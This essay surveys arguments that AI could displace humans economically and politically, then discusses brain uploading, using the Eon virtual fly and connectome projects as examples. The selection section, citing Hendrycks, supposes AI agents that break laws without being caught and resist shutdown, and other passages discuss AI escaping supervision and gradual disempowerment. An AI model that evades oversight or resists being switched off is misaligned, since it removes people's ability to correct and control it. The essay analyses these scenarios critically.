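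The proof applies to the total, not to each person. If a software breakthrough automates the last task a group's skills are good for, that group's pay drops at once to the cost of the computing that does the task.

Total wages can hold up even though the cap on a job might be $0.20 an hour, because what a wage buys depends on prices. Twenty cents is tolerable if machines have made everything people need equally cheap, but disastrous if food and housing depend on land and energy that AI companies also want and can pay more for. Restrepo accepts that his proof breaks down in that case, because the zone without AGI would have to bid for land against everyone else. He expects AI to help expand the supply of energy and other scarce resources. He shows that wages and rents together would still rise even if it didn't, though landlords would benefit more than tenants.

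The cost premise is plausible for money wages, but whether people could live on those wages depends largely on the price of land and energy.

### The comparison with horses

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* quotes an early forecast of displacement. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

Horses are the best-known workers that machines have displaced. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, and by Ricardo's logic they must have had a comparative advantage in some of them, but they were displaced anyway. Once a tractor did the work for less than the price of a horse's feed, farmers had no reason to keep buying feed, and they had other uses for the land that grew it.

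Horses fit the cost premise very well but the rest of the argument much less well. They couldn't own pasture, retreat to a zone without tractors, buy shares in a tractor company, vote or go to court, and their owners decided whether they bred. People can do all the things that horses couldn't, but some have neither property nor a government that listens to them, and for them the comparison is uncomfortably close.

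Butler's dogs had a different fate: most no longer herd or guard anything, yet people go on feeding them because they like having them around. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk still expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. A pet Labrador lives comfortably but doesn't decide where it lives or whether it has puppies.

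### Competition and natural selection

According to the competition premise, a firm that wants to keep its human staff and managers can't, because rivals that hand more decisions to AI will undercut it. Dan Hendrycks (2023) turns this into an argument about evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

Natural selection, as the biologist Richard Lewontin defined it, doesn't require genes. It occurs wherever individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

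Hendrycks next argues that selection tends to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. If one business agent has the rule "never break the law" and another has the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", the second has more options, so it will tend to make more money and more firms will adopt it. Likewise, an agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Such traits could build up fast, because a generation of AI might take minutes. Careful developers couldn't solve the problem by building altruistic systems, because other developers' less altruistic systems would outcompete theirs.

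Selection can remove traits that don't help with copying if nothing else preserves them. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman let viral RNA copy itself in a dish of raw materials and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220 because strands that kept only what they needed for copying outcompeted the rest. Sotala fears that AI systems without any regard for human life could outcompete others in the same way.

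But a trait doesn't have to be nasty to spread. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, makes this clear. If traits don't change during copying, then

change in the average trait = covariance between trait and number of copies ÷ average number of copies.

A trait becomes more common if systems that have more of it are copied more. If customers prefer obedient systems, obedience spreads. Selfishness spreads only if selfish systems are copied more in the market, and Hendrycks needs evidence that they would be. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that he puts the probability of doom above 80% but gives a verbal argument where a formal model would be useful.

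Boudry and Friederich object that AI development looks more like breeding than like evolution in the wild. Dog breeders also select ruthlessly, and they have produced docile animals. Engineers borrow ideas from rival systems and make large, planned changes, whereas blind evolution mostly works by small changes passed from parent to offspring. The breeding analogy seems right for AI systems that a company trains, sells and can withdraw. But it doesn't fully address the example of the two business agents, because a buyer may prefer an agent that cheats others on the buyer's behalf.

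Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry discusses a newer paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone's control. They warn that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest.

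AI developers are already handing some of their work over to AI. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces evidence that Burnham, the British prime minister, gave to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Burnham read out a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. The institute wrote that it is "highly uncertain" how far the process will go.

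There is also some evidence that competing AI labs can restrain themselves. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that on 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, even if it meant less growth. Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, but we wouldn't expect even an endorsement if competition left the labs no choice.

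### Institutions that no longer need people

Hendrycks worries about AI systems that work against people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its user asked.

Their argument starts from the fact that economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, shopping and going on strike, and partly because none of them can run without people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools. A dictator needs soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

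If AI takes over the work, this dependence ends. Businesses no longer need staff, governments no longer need taxes on wages, and rulers no longer need human soldiers or police. People also become less able to steer these institutions deliberately, because a strike is no threat if nobody needs the strikers. AI systems would also follow existing bad incentives more effectively, for example by producing more addictive entertainment.

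Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the damage, it would be hard to use one institution to rescue another, because the damage spreads between institutions. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder to pass laws against doing so. In their account, people eventually can no longer command resources or affect what happens.

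They distinguish two versions of this ending. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but most economic activity has nothing to do with them and they can't redirect it. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and shelter because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which is also the weak point in Restrepo's proof.

The best historical evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is one exception. It has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Good institutions can evidently survive a windfall, but Norway has always needed many of its citizens to work, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if hardly any were needed.

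*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress would continue uninterrupted while humans lost power. That does look doubtful, because AI needs chip factories, power stations and a good deal of public order, and millions of people who had lost their incomes might disrupt all of these while they still could. Such a crisis could stop humans from losing more power, but it would also cause suffering.

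### Ownership, transfers and law

If most income goes to the owners of computing, what people own will matter more than what they earn from work. Restrepo suggests either providing a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and paying everyone a share of the returns. In a very rich economy, even a small share could support a person well.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that government transfers may only move the problem from the economy to politics. A government has to listen to taxpayers because it depends on their money, and citizens would have much less leverage if they depended on government payments instead. For the payments to continue, the state would have to stay well disposed towards people it no longer needed, possibly for centuries.

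This is a strong objection to benefits that a minister can cancel. It is weaker against property that people already hold, such as shares in a pension fund, because courts protect property even from governments. But somebody has to enforce the courts' decisions, and if the police are machines, enforcement depends largely on who commands them.

Laws can also change how humans and AI compete. Governments tax and heavily regulate human labour but place few equivalent burdens on AI, which gives firms an extra reason to automate. A legislature could reverse that advantage or require a named person to approve certain decisions. It could also bar AI systems from owning property, which would prevent them from effectively owning themselves, a possibility Kulveit and colleagues raise.

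All these measures are easiest to pass while people still have the bargaining power that comes from being needed. If the displacement argument is right about the later stages, waiting until wages have collapsed would be a mistake.

### Losing wages, losing control and dying out

"Displacement" can mean losing wages, control or life, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these losses than for others. Losing one does not always mean losing the rest. A retired person with a good pension has no wage but still votes and owns things, and a well-treated pet has no control but is in no danger of starving.

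The historical record on wages is reassuring. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, even as tractors, assembly lines and computers spread. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and let people move to harder ones, which AI may take as well. This is reasonable, but the forecast still rests on theory, since Restrepo's paper is a mathematical model and doesn't use data on AI's effects on jobs or pay.

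The evidence about control is more direct. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This is a reason to take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't show that it will happen, and it mainly concerns systems that escape supervision. People would also lose control if they willingly handed decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking this with measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI.

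Extinction is the outcome with the least evidence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a possible route, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues think permanent disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, but they don't estimate the likelihood. The main precedent is what people have done to other animals. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of all mammals by weight, and that the survival of gorillas depends on human decisions. So a more intelligent species can crowd out others without particularly meaning to. But gorillas didn't build humans and never had the chance to set the rules. For unemployment to end in extinction, property, public support and people's ability to feed and defend themselves would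 all have to fail everywhere.

### The dispute over human control

A public argument in November 2026 bears on whether people have a choice about being displaced. On 25 November, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should, once it is safe. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. If AI makes fewer fatal mistakes than people, insisting on human decisions leads to more deaths. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also supported keeping people in charge of the future.

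Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that efficiency would never justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published. Five days later, Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (British Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

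The people quoted here mostly argued about what society should do, which would be pointless if competition had already decided the outcome. Their arguments are modest evidence that displacement is partly a choice. But executives have commercial reasons to sound supportive of human control, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking that way without changing what they build.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is also harder to apply than it sounds, because drafting a law, assessing a tax bill and deciding which patients to treat first are all tasks. An official who approves an AI's work on all of these, without the time to check it or the knowledge to question it, governs only formally. Control would then have passed to AI without anyone voting for it, as hospitals, banks and ministries each delegated jobs to systems that did them better.

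## What counts as an upload

Anyone who hopes to upload themselves, whether to keep up with machines or to outlive their body, needs to know what would count as success. This became a practical question in March 2026, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Several neuroscientists said it had not. The company acknowledged most of the limitations they raised in its own technical account, and much of the dispute was about what "upload" means.

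### Simulation, emulation and upload

Zanichelli and colleagues take their basic definitions from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system when it starts from the same conditions and gets the same inputs, but it may produce those outputs in any way. An emulation also gives the same outputs, but it produces them by reproducing the original's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail.

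*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on Eon's announcement, illustrates the difference with a games console. A program that emulates the Nintendo 64 on a laptop reproduces the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware, so a game behaves as it would on the original machine. A weather simulation uses much coarser processes than the real atmosphere. It can forecast next week's temperature fairly well, then breaks down further ahead. (The comparison is a little unfair to weather forecasters. Weather is chaotic, so even a perfect model would drift away from the real thing after a tiny error in the starting measurements. Brains may be similar.)

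Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the level of detail considered. A model that copies how neurons signal to one another but ignores the chemistry inside them is an emulation at the level of cells and at best a simulation of anything smaller. Nobody knows which level a brain needs. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the answer also depends on what the emulation is for. An upload has to get thoughts, memories and feelings right, and an observer may not be able to judge those from behaviour.

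Only an individual emulation counts as an upload, because it reproduces one particular brain, with that individual's memories and character. A generic emulation uses data from many individuals to reproduce a typical brain of its species, so it isn't a copy of any particular individual.

The difference between a generic brain and a particular individual's is smaller in flies than in people. Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what the circuits do, whereas learning plays a much larger role in the mammalian cortex. A generic fly might therefore be quite close to any given fly, but we shouldn't expect a generic human to be as close to any given person.

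### What a minimal emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a minimum standard for a model to count as an emulation. The standard covers seven features, each rated on a scale that starts at pure simulation.

| Feature | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly those of the whole body |
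| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Model of each neuron | Not specified | Several compartments, so parts of a cell can act differently |
| Neuromodulation (chemicals that change how circuits respond) | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None or very coarse | Microseconds or finer |

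Even the "minimal" standard is ambitious. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten dimensions, none did well on all of them, and some of the features they looked for were missing from every model.

Meeting the standard wouldn't show that a model is faithful, either. A model with the right kinds of parts and every synapse in the right place could still behave nothing like the animal if the synapses had the wrong strengths. Faithfulness is measured separately, by how closely the model's predictions match a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the brain's neurons, because other people use it loosely.

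Some of the seven requirements may turn out to be unnecessary. If a model with much simpler neurons matched a living animal in every test anyone could devise, it would be odd not to call it an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle which details matter, so their standard is best read as an informed guess.

### An imitation trained on someone's writing

The easiest way to copy a person would be to train a language model on everything they have written. Zanichelli and colleagues use a diary as their example. With enough entries, the model could write convincing new ones in the same style and with the same opinions. But if someone asked it about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would include the physical trace of the memory if one existed, so it would either recall the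 holiday or report that it had no memory of it.

A diary holds far less information than its writer's brain. Many different brains could have produced the same diary, so the text isn't enough to identify which one did. Writing a thousand words a day for sixty years would produce about 22 million words, or about 130 megabytes of text. Storing a single bit for each of the cortex's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 100,000 times as much.

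That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Much of the brain's wiring may be redundant, and a language model has already learned from the writing of millions of people, so the diary only has to show how this person differs from them. This should work well for traits that come up repeatedly, but the model can't recover an afternoon that nobody recorded, because knowing about other people doesn't reveal what happened to this one.

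In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in August 2024, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen makes nearly the same distinction but is more hopeful about what survives. He describes writing online as creating "a sort of immortality", because future AI models will learn from the text. He expects them to recover any stable characteristic, meaning one that a person would keep after a blow to the head and amnesia, but not how someone felt at a particular time or what they thought of some film, unless they wrote it down. He therefore tries to record more of his own preferences and judgements, on the grounds that an AI "cannot eat ice cream for you".

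People also edit themselves when they write. Branwen suggests writing "for the persona you would like to become", and a model trained on that writing would learn the persona, including its flattering omissions. Adding private messages and voice recordings would help. But even a model that answered every question correctly would be a simulation if it produced those answers by predicting text. A family that wants to hear a familiar voice might not mind, but someone who hopes to wake up inside the computer has more reason to, because the processes that did their thinking were never copied.

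### Eon Systems' virtual fly

Eon's virtual fly is at least based on a real brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that the company built it mostly from other people's published work. The wiring came from FlyWire, which in October 2024 published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain. That brain came from a female and had 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

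A connectome is only a map, and somebody has to add a functional model before it can do anything. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues had done this in 2024 with about the simplest equations available. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, while the total steadily leaks away. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. Every neuron has the same settings, and the effect of one neuron on another is

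effect of a spike = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × constant,

with plus for neurons that excite their neighbours and minus for those that inhibit them. Mineault explains that Shiu's team used one constant for the entire brain and found it by trial and error.

When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the connectome and set off the feeding response. Max Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the activity patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, though most of the virtual brain was silent during the test.

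Eon combined this brain model with another published model, which covers 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, and with a virtual body called NeuroMechFly. The body has 87 joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The whole system runs in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust gathering on the fly's antennae, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
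2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads through its neurons.
3. The software reads a few output neurons that Eon chose because biologists already knew roughly what they do. Some control steering or forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers in the body, trained beforehand to imitate real flies, turn these signals into movement for the next 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

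In Eon's video, the fly walks towards some food, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The Verge couldn't make sense of the 91% figure in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), and Eon's technical account doesn't explain it.

The main objection to calling the virtual fly an upload is that its brain model doesn't produce the leg movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements. The virtual fly has none of these neurons. Its brain model in effect sends "go forward", and a controller with walking already built in moves all six legs. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* therefore argues that a short script could replace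 the entire connectome and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a virtual fly body the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm that has 302 neurons and no legs. They sent random combinations of readings from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The worm's wiring stayed fixed, so only the artificial network learned. The resulting creature walked very much like a real fly. Brunton and colleagues call it "biologically meaningless" and think a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's connectome.

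So realistic walking is no evidence that a brain model is any good. But the experiment doesn't show that Eon's model is worthless. Eon used output neurons with known roles in steering and grooming, while the worm's neurons had no sensible connection to a fly's legs. Shiu's model had also passed some checks against real flies before anyone gave it a body. Those checks are the main evidence for it, and the video adds very little.

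Eon could find out how much the connectome contributes by scrambling the connections and rerunning the demonstration. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggests this kind of control in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In the same article, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that any random network might produce a walking fly when connected in this way, and that Eon hasn't published enough detail to tell whether its model does better.

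Eon's technical account is much more careful than the announcement. It describes the visual activity in the video as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. It also says that staff chose by hand how strongly the output neurons should influence the body, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Andregg acknowledges in the announcement that the fly can't form long-term memories. Shiu told The Transmitter that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an "embodied model".

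Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge's reporter put the criticisms to him. He said he doesn't think of uploading as "a binary concept", that there are "different levels" of upload, and that much work remains to reach the level people might want for themselves.

He is right that emulation comes in degrees. Zanichelli and colleagues' standard is itself a set of scales, which a model can move up one at a time. But *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that if Eon's fly is a partial upload, then so was Shiu's 2024 model, and so is any brain model that uses real wiring. This seems a good reply, because if "partial upload" covers all of those, the term no longer indicates how close a real upload is.

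"Upload" also implies that one particular animal is now in the computer. Eon's fly combines the wiring of one fly with the body of another and a model of vision that doesn't describe any specific fly. Eon hasn't shown that the simulation behaves more like the female whose wiring it uses than like any other fly. It is a simplified generic model that comes close to meeting one of the seven minimum requirements, the wiring, and falls well short on most of the others.

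### The male fly that played Doom

Six months later, on 3 September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus, Google Research and their partners released a complete connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which gave fly modellers a map that included the nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, with 125 million connections. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counts 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types.

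According to MRC-LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 12% of the neurons in the male fly brain are wired differently from the female's, so anyone building a model of a typical fly brain has to choose a sex.

The day after the release, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, posted a video of the connectome controlling a fly in the game Minecraft. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the video had millions of views within a day. Other people soon had the fly playing Doom and Beat Saber, trading bitcoin and writing LinkedIn posts. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes developer Alex Wormuth's Doom setup. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the software translates neural activity into game controls, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells, which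 is meant to teach the fly to do better. In another developer's version of Super Mario 64, Mario jumped around and kept bumping into walls.

Flies have no neurons for pressing a fire button, so the developer has to decide which neural activity counts as which command, and a clever enough translation can account for most of the performance in the game. Mineault looked into the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to action. The Beat Saber fly's creator said that it had trained too heavily on one song and couldn't cope with others, so it can't have relied much on what it saw. Other developers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or trained the system through it. In these cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point", which gives it the same role as Brunton and colleagues' worm.

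He also says that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal takes effect, or the electrical properties of the neurons. Modellers have to guess these, take them from other experiments, or adjust them until the output looks right.

Mineault still welcomes the fad because it gets people interested in real neuroscience. He calls the nerve cord a potential "game changer", since a brain model could now drive a virtual body through the fly's own circuits instead of a few hand-picked neurons. But he considers a full loop through an intact connectome a research problem. The new map removes one objection to Eon's fly, the missing nerve cord, but the synaptic strengths are still unknown and the model still doesn't learn.

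### A simulation with 86 billion neurons

A model can also have a very impressive number of neurons but far too little wiring data. In December 2024, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai published a simulation on the scale of the whole human brain (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024). Schons calls it the closest thing yet to a true human brain model. It had 86 billion neurons, needed about 14,000 graphics chips, and ran at about 1/120 of real speed. At that rate, the roughly five minutes of brain activity it covered would take ten hours to simulate.

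The connections are the simulation's weak point. Schons reports that the team extrapolated the entire wiring diagram from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. Such a scan can suggest which regions are linked, but it is far too coarse to show a single cell or synapse. The team also gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, five to ten times fewer than in reality. The simulation therefore contains only an outline of the team member's anatomy and none of their memories.

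The simulation includes all of the brain's neurons, so it easily passes the 90% threshold for a "whole brain". But the threshold only counts neurons, and a simulation with the right number of neurons but invented connections would not work like the original brain.

The speed of 1/120 is the slowest case. Lu and colleagues needed 65 seconds to compute one second of activity when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. Real neurons probably average fewer than 7 spikes a second, so 1/120 may understate the simulation's speed at realistic firing rates, though a realistic number of synapses would slow it down again. Speed isn't what disqualifies the simulation as an upload, because a faithful emulation would still be an emulation at 1/120 of real speed.

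Zanichelli and colleagues treat simulations of this size as feasibility tests. This one showed that a supercomputer can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but not that anyone knows how to connect the neurons.

### Tests for an uploaded animal

Researchers have no agreed tests for whether an animal has been uploaded. Zanichelli and colleagues count this among the field's main problems, and the Carboncopies Foundation is developing a public challenge to address it. A good simulation can produce convincing outputs without the right internal workings, so a useful test has to check for something that would be very hard to produce without them.

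An emulation of a particular individual, unlike a generic one, has that individual's memories. Suppose researchers train one fly to avoid a smell by pairing it with an electric shock, leave her sister untrained, and then scan both brains. If the emulations capture individual memories, only the trained fly's emulation should avoid the smell. The people building the emulations mustn't know which fly was trained, or they could build in the expected result.

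The emulation also has to keep learning. If researchers pair a new smell with a shock in the virtual world, the emulation should learn to avoid the smell after about as many trials as a living fly needs, and forget at about the same rate. Eon's fly would fail this test because its synapses never change.

To test an emulation fairly in a novel situation, the builders should have to finish the model before anyone chooses the situation. Otherwise they can tune it to the test, as happened with the Beat Saber fly and its one song. Since a living fly never does precisely the same thing twice, researchers could film it for several days before the scan to measure how much its behavior varies from day to day. The emulation should differ from those recordings by about that much. If other flies match the recordings as well as the emulation does, the emulation is generic.

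Deliberate interference may be the hardest test to fake. Researchers can use light to switch chosen neurons on or off in a living fly (optogenetics), then do the same to the corresponding neurons in the model and compare the effects. A script that only grooms, feeds and walks has no neurons to switch off. A model that has merely learned to produce the right behaviour will probably respond wrongly, because its parts don't do the same jobs as the fly's. A builder also couldn't prepare for every combination of neurons, because there are far too many.

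The Carboncopies Foundation wants to check internal activity as well, including when the animal isn't performing a task. For example, flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass. Activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, and should do the same in an emulation, although nobody watching the fly from outside would see it.

Most of these tests would be much harder to do on people. Doctors couldn't switch off parts of a healthy patient's brain for comparison, and destructive scanning would leave no original to observe. Friends and relatives would probably rely on conversation, where a language model trained on the person's messages does best. A better test would be for the person to hide something before the scan without telling anyone or writing down where it was. An upload might remember the hiding place, but a model trained on the person's records could only guess.

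## What copying a human brain would take

An upload could remember that hiding place only if the scan had recorded the right synapses and the software reproduced how they worked in the brain. On generous assumptions, scanning the wiring of one human brain would take about 16,500 microscopes running for a year, and nobody has yet built a microscope that is both fast and sharp enough. The work of turning that wiring into a working brain is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't know all the rules by which synapses change. The computer is the smallest problem, since existing clusters can hold a fairly detailed emulation.

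### Scanning with electrons

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, following every fibre and finding every synapse requires voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres a side. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, but an electron microscope can show details smaller than one nanometre.

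To prepare a brain for electron microscopy, technicians fill its blood vessels with chemicals that lock the cells in place, remove it from the skull, and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes visible. They can then cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and shoot electrons through each. Or they can image the surface of the tissue, shave off a layer with a diamond knife or a beam of ions, and image the new surface.

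The resulting pictures show the outline of every cell, the synapses, and the tiny packets of chemicals that neurons release there. But they show very little chemistry. Two synapses can look alike but behave differently because they have different receptors, the proteins that detect the released chemicals. Electron microscopy also tends to miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between neurons.

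Some of the missing information can be guessed from anatomy. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment on slices of mouse cortex in which researchers measured the strength of synapses electrically and then imaged the same synapses. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. This is encouraging for efforts to infer a brain's functional properties from dead tissue, though the experiment covered only one property in one brain region of one species.

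### Making the tissue bigger

Expansion microscopy gets around the resolution limit of light microscopes by enlarging the brain tissue. Technicians soak a preserved slice in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, attach the tissue's proteins to the gel, and loosen the tissue so it won't resist stretching. When they add water, the gel swells and pulls the proteins apart evenly. Schons compares the gel to the absorbent filling in nappies.

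If the tissue expands 16-fold in each direction, points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to separate them. The volume grows about 4,100-fold, so a 1.2-litre human brain would become roughly five cubic metres of gel.

The main attraction is that particular proteins can be shown in colour. Technicians add glowing antibodies that stick to some proteins, then wash them off and repeat with others. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have shown more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain this way. A 2025 method called LICONN combined a stain for all protein with markers for different kinds of synapse and for gap junctions. Researchers used it to trace neurons about as accurately as with the best electron microscopy, using a fairly cheap microscope. However, gels can swell unevenly, and nobody has tried the technique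 on anything close to the size of a human brain.

Electron and expansion microscopy both destroy the brain. The fixing chemicals permanently stop the cells from working, and later steps cut the tissue up or turn it mostly into gel and water. X-rays can pass through thicker pieces and often leave the sample intact, but the tissue is still dead. The largest X-ray project aims to image a whole human brain at 300 nanometres, which would show cells and long fibres but not individual synapses. Other teams have identified synapses with X-rays, but only in small, specially prepared samples.

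### Why nobody can scan a living brain this finely

Brain tissue scatters light, so even the deepest-reaching microscopes can image only about 1.3 millimetres into a living brain, and a human brain is some 93 millimetres high. Electron beams can pass through only a very thin slice. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reaches the whole brain safely, but the sharpest scanners that Zanichelli and colleagues list produce voxels about half a millimetre wide, which is 50,000 times too coarse in each direction. Ultrasound currently resolves about a tenth of a millimetre.

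A living brain also pulses with every heartbeat and keeps changing its synapses, whereas preserved tissue stays still for as long as the microscopes need. A scan of a living brain would have to be fast, and it would have to send an enormous amount of information out through the skull or through implants without overheating the tissue. Kurzweil's capillary robots were meant to avoid this by working from inside the brain. Such a scan may be physically possible, but no existing method comes close, so anyone uploaded with known techniques would lose the original brain.

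### Correcting the map

After the scan, software has to work out which voxels belong to which neuron. An axon one millimetre long can run through 50,000 images, and the software can lose it in any of them. The software can make split errors, which break one neuron into several pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different neurons. A single merge error could attach thousands of synapses to the wrong cell.

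People have traditionally corrected these mistakes by hand, a step called proofreading. In the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses, a cubic millimetre of cortex published in 2024, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. They had finished 104 of about 16,000 cells when the team released the data. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. Most of these neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, which may take less time, but large neurons would take longer because a cubic millimetre contains only part of each one, and proofreaders would have to follow its axon across the whole brain.

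Proofreading is also the main expense for a mouse brain. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, estimates that the electron microscopy would cost $300 million and the proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion.

Better software is one remedy. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, generates many ways of joining the fragments, then uses a second neural network to check whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. Schons explains that this network learned from thousands of reconstructions that people had already checked. On high-quality images of mouse brain, PATHFINDER let a proofreader get through up to 84 times as much tissue.

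Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If that means an hour of one proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 7 million hours, which is a large but affordable project. A human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or nine million working years, so a human scan needs software that rarely needs human help.

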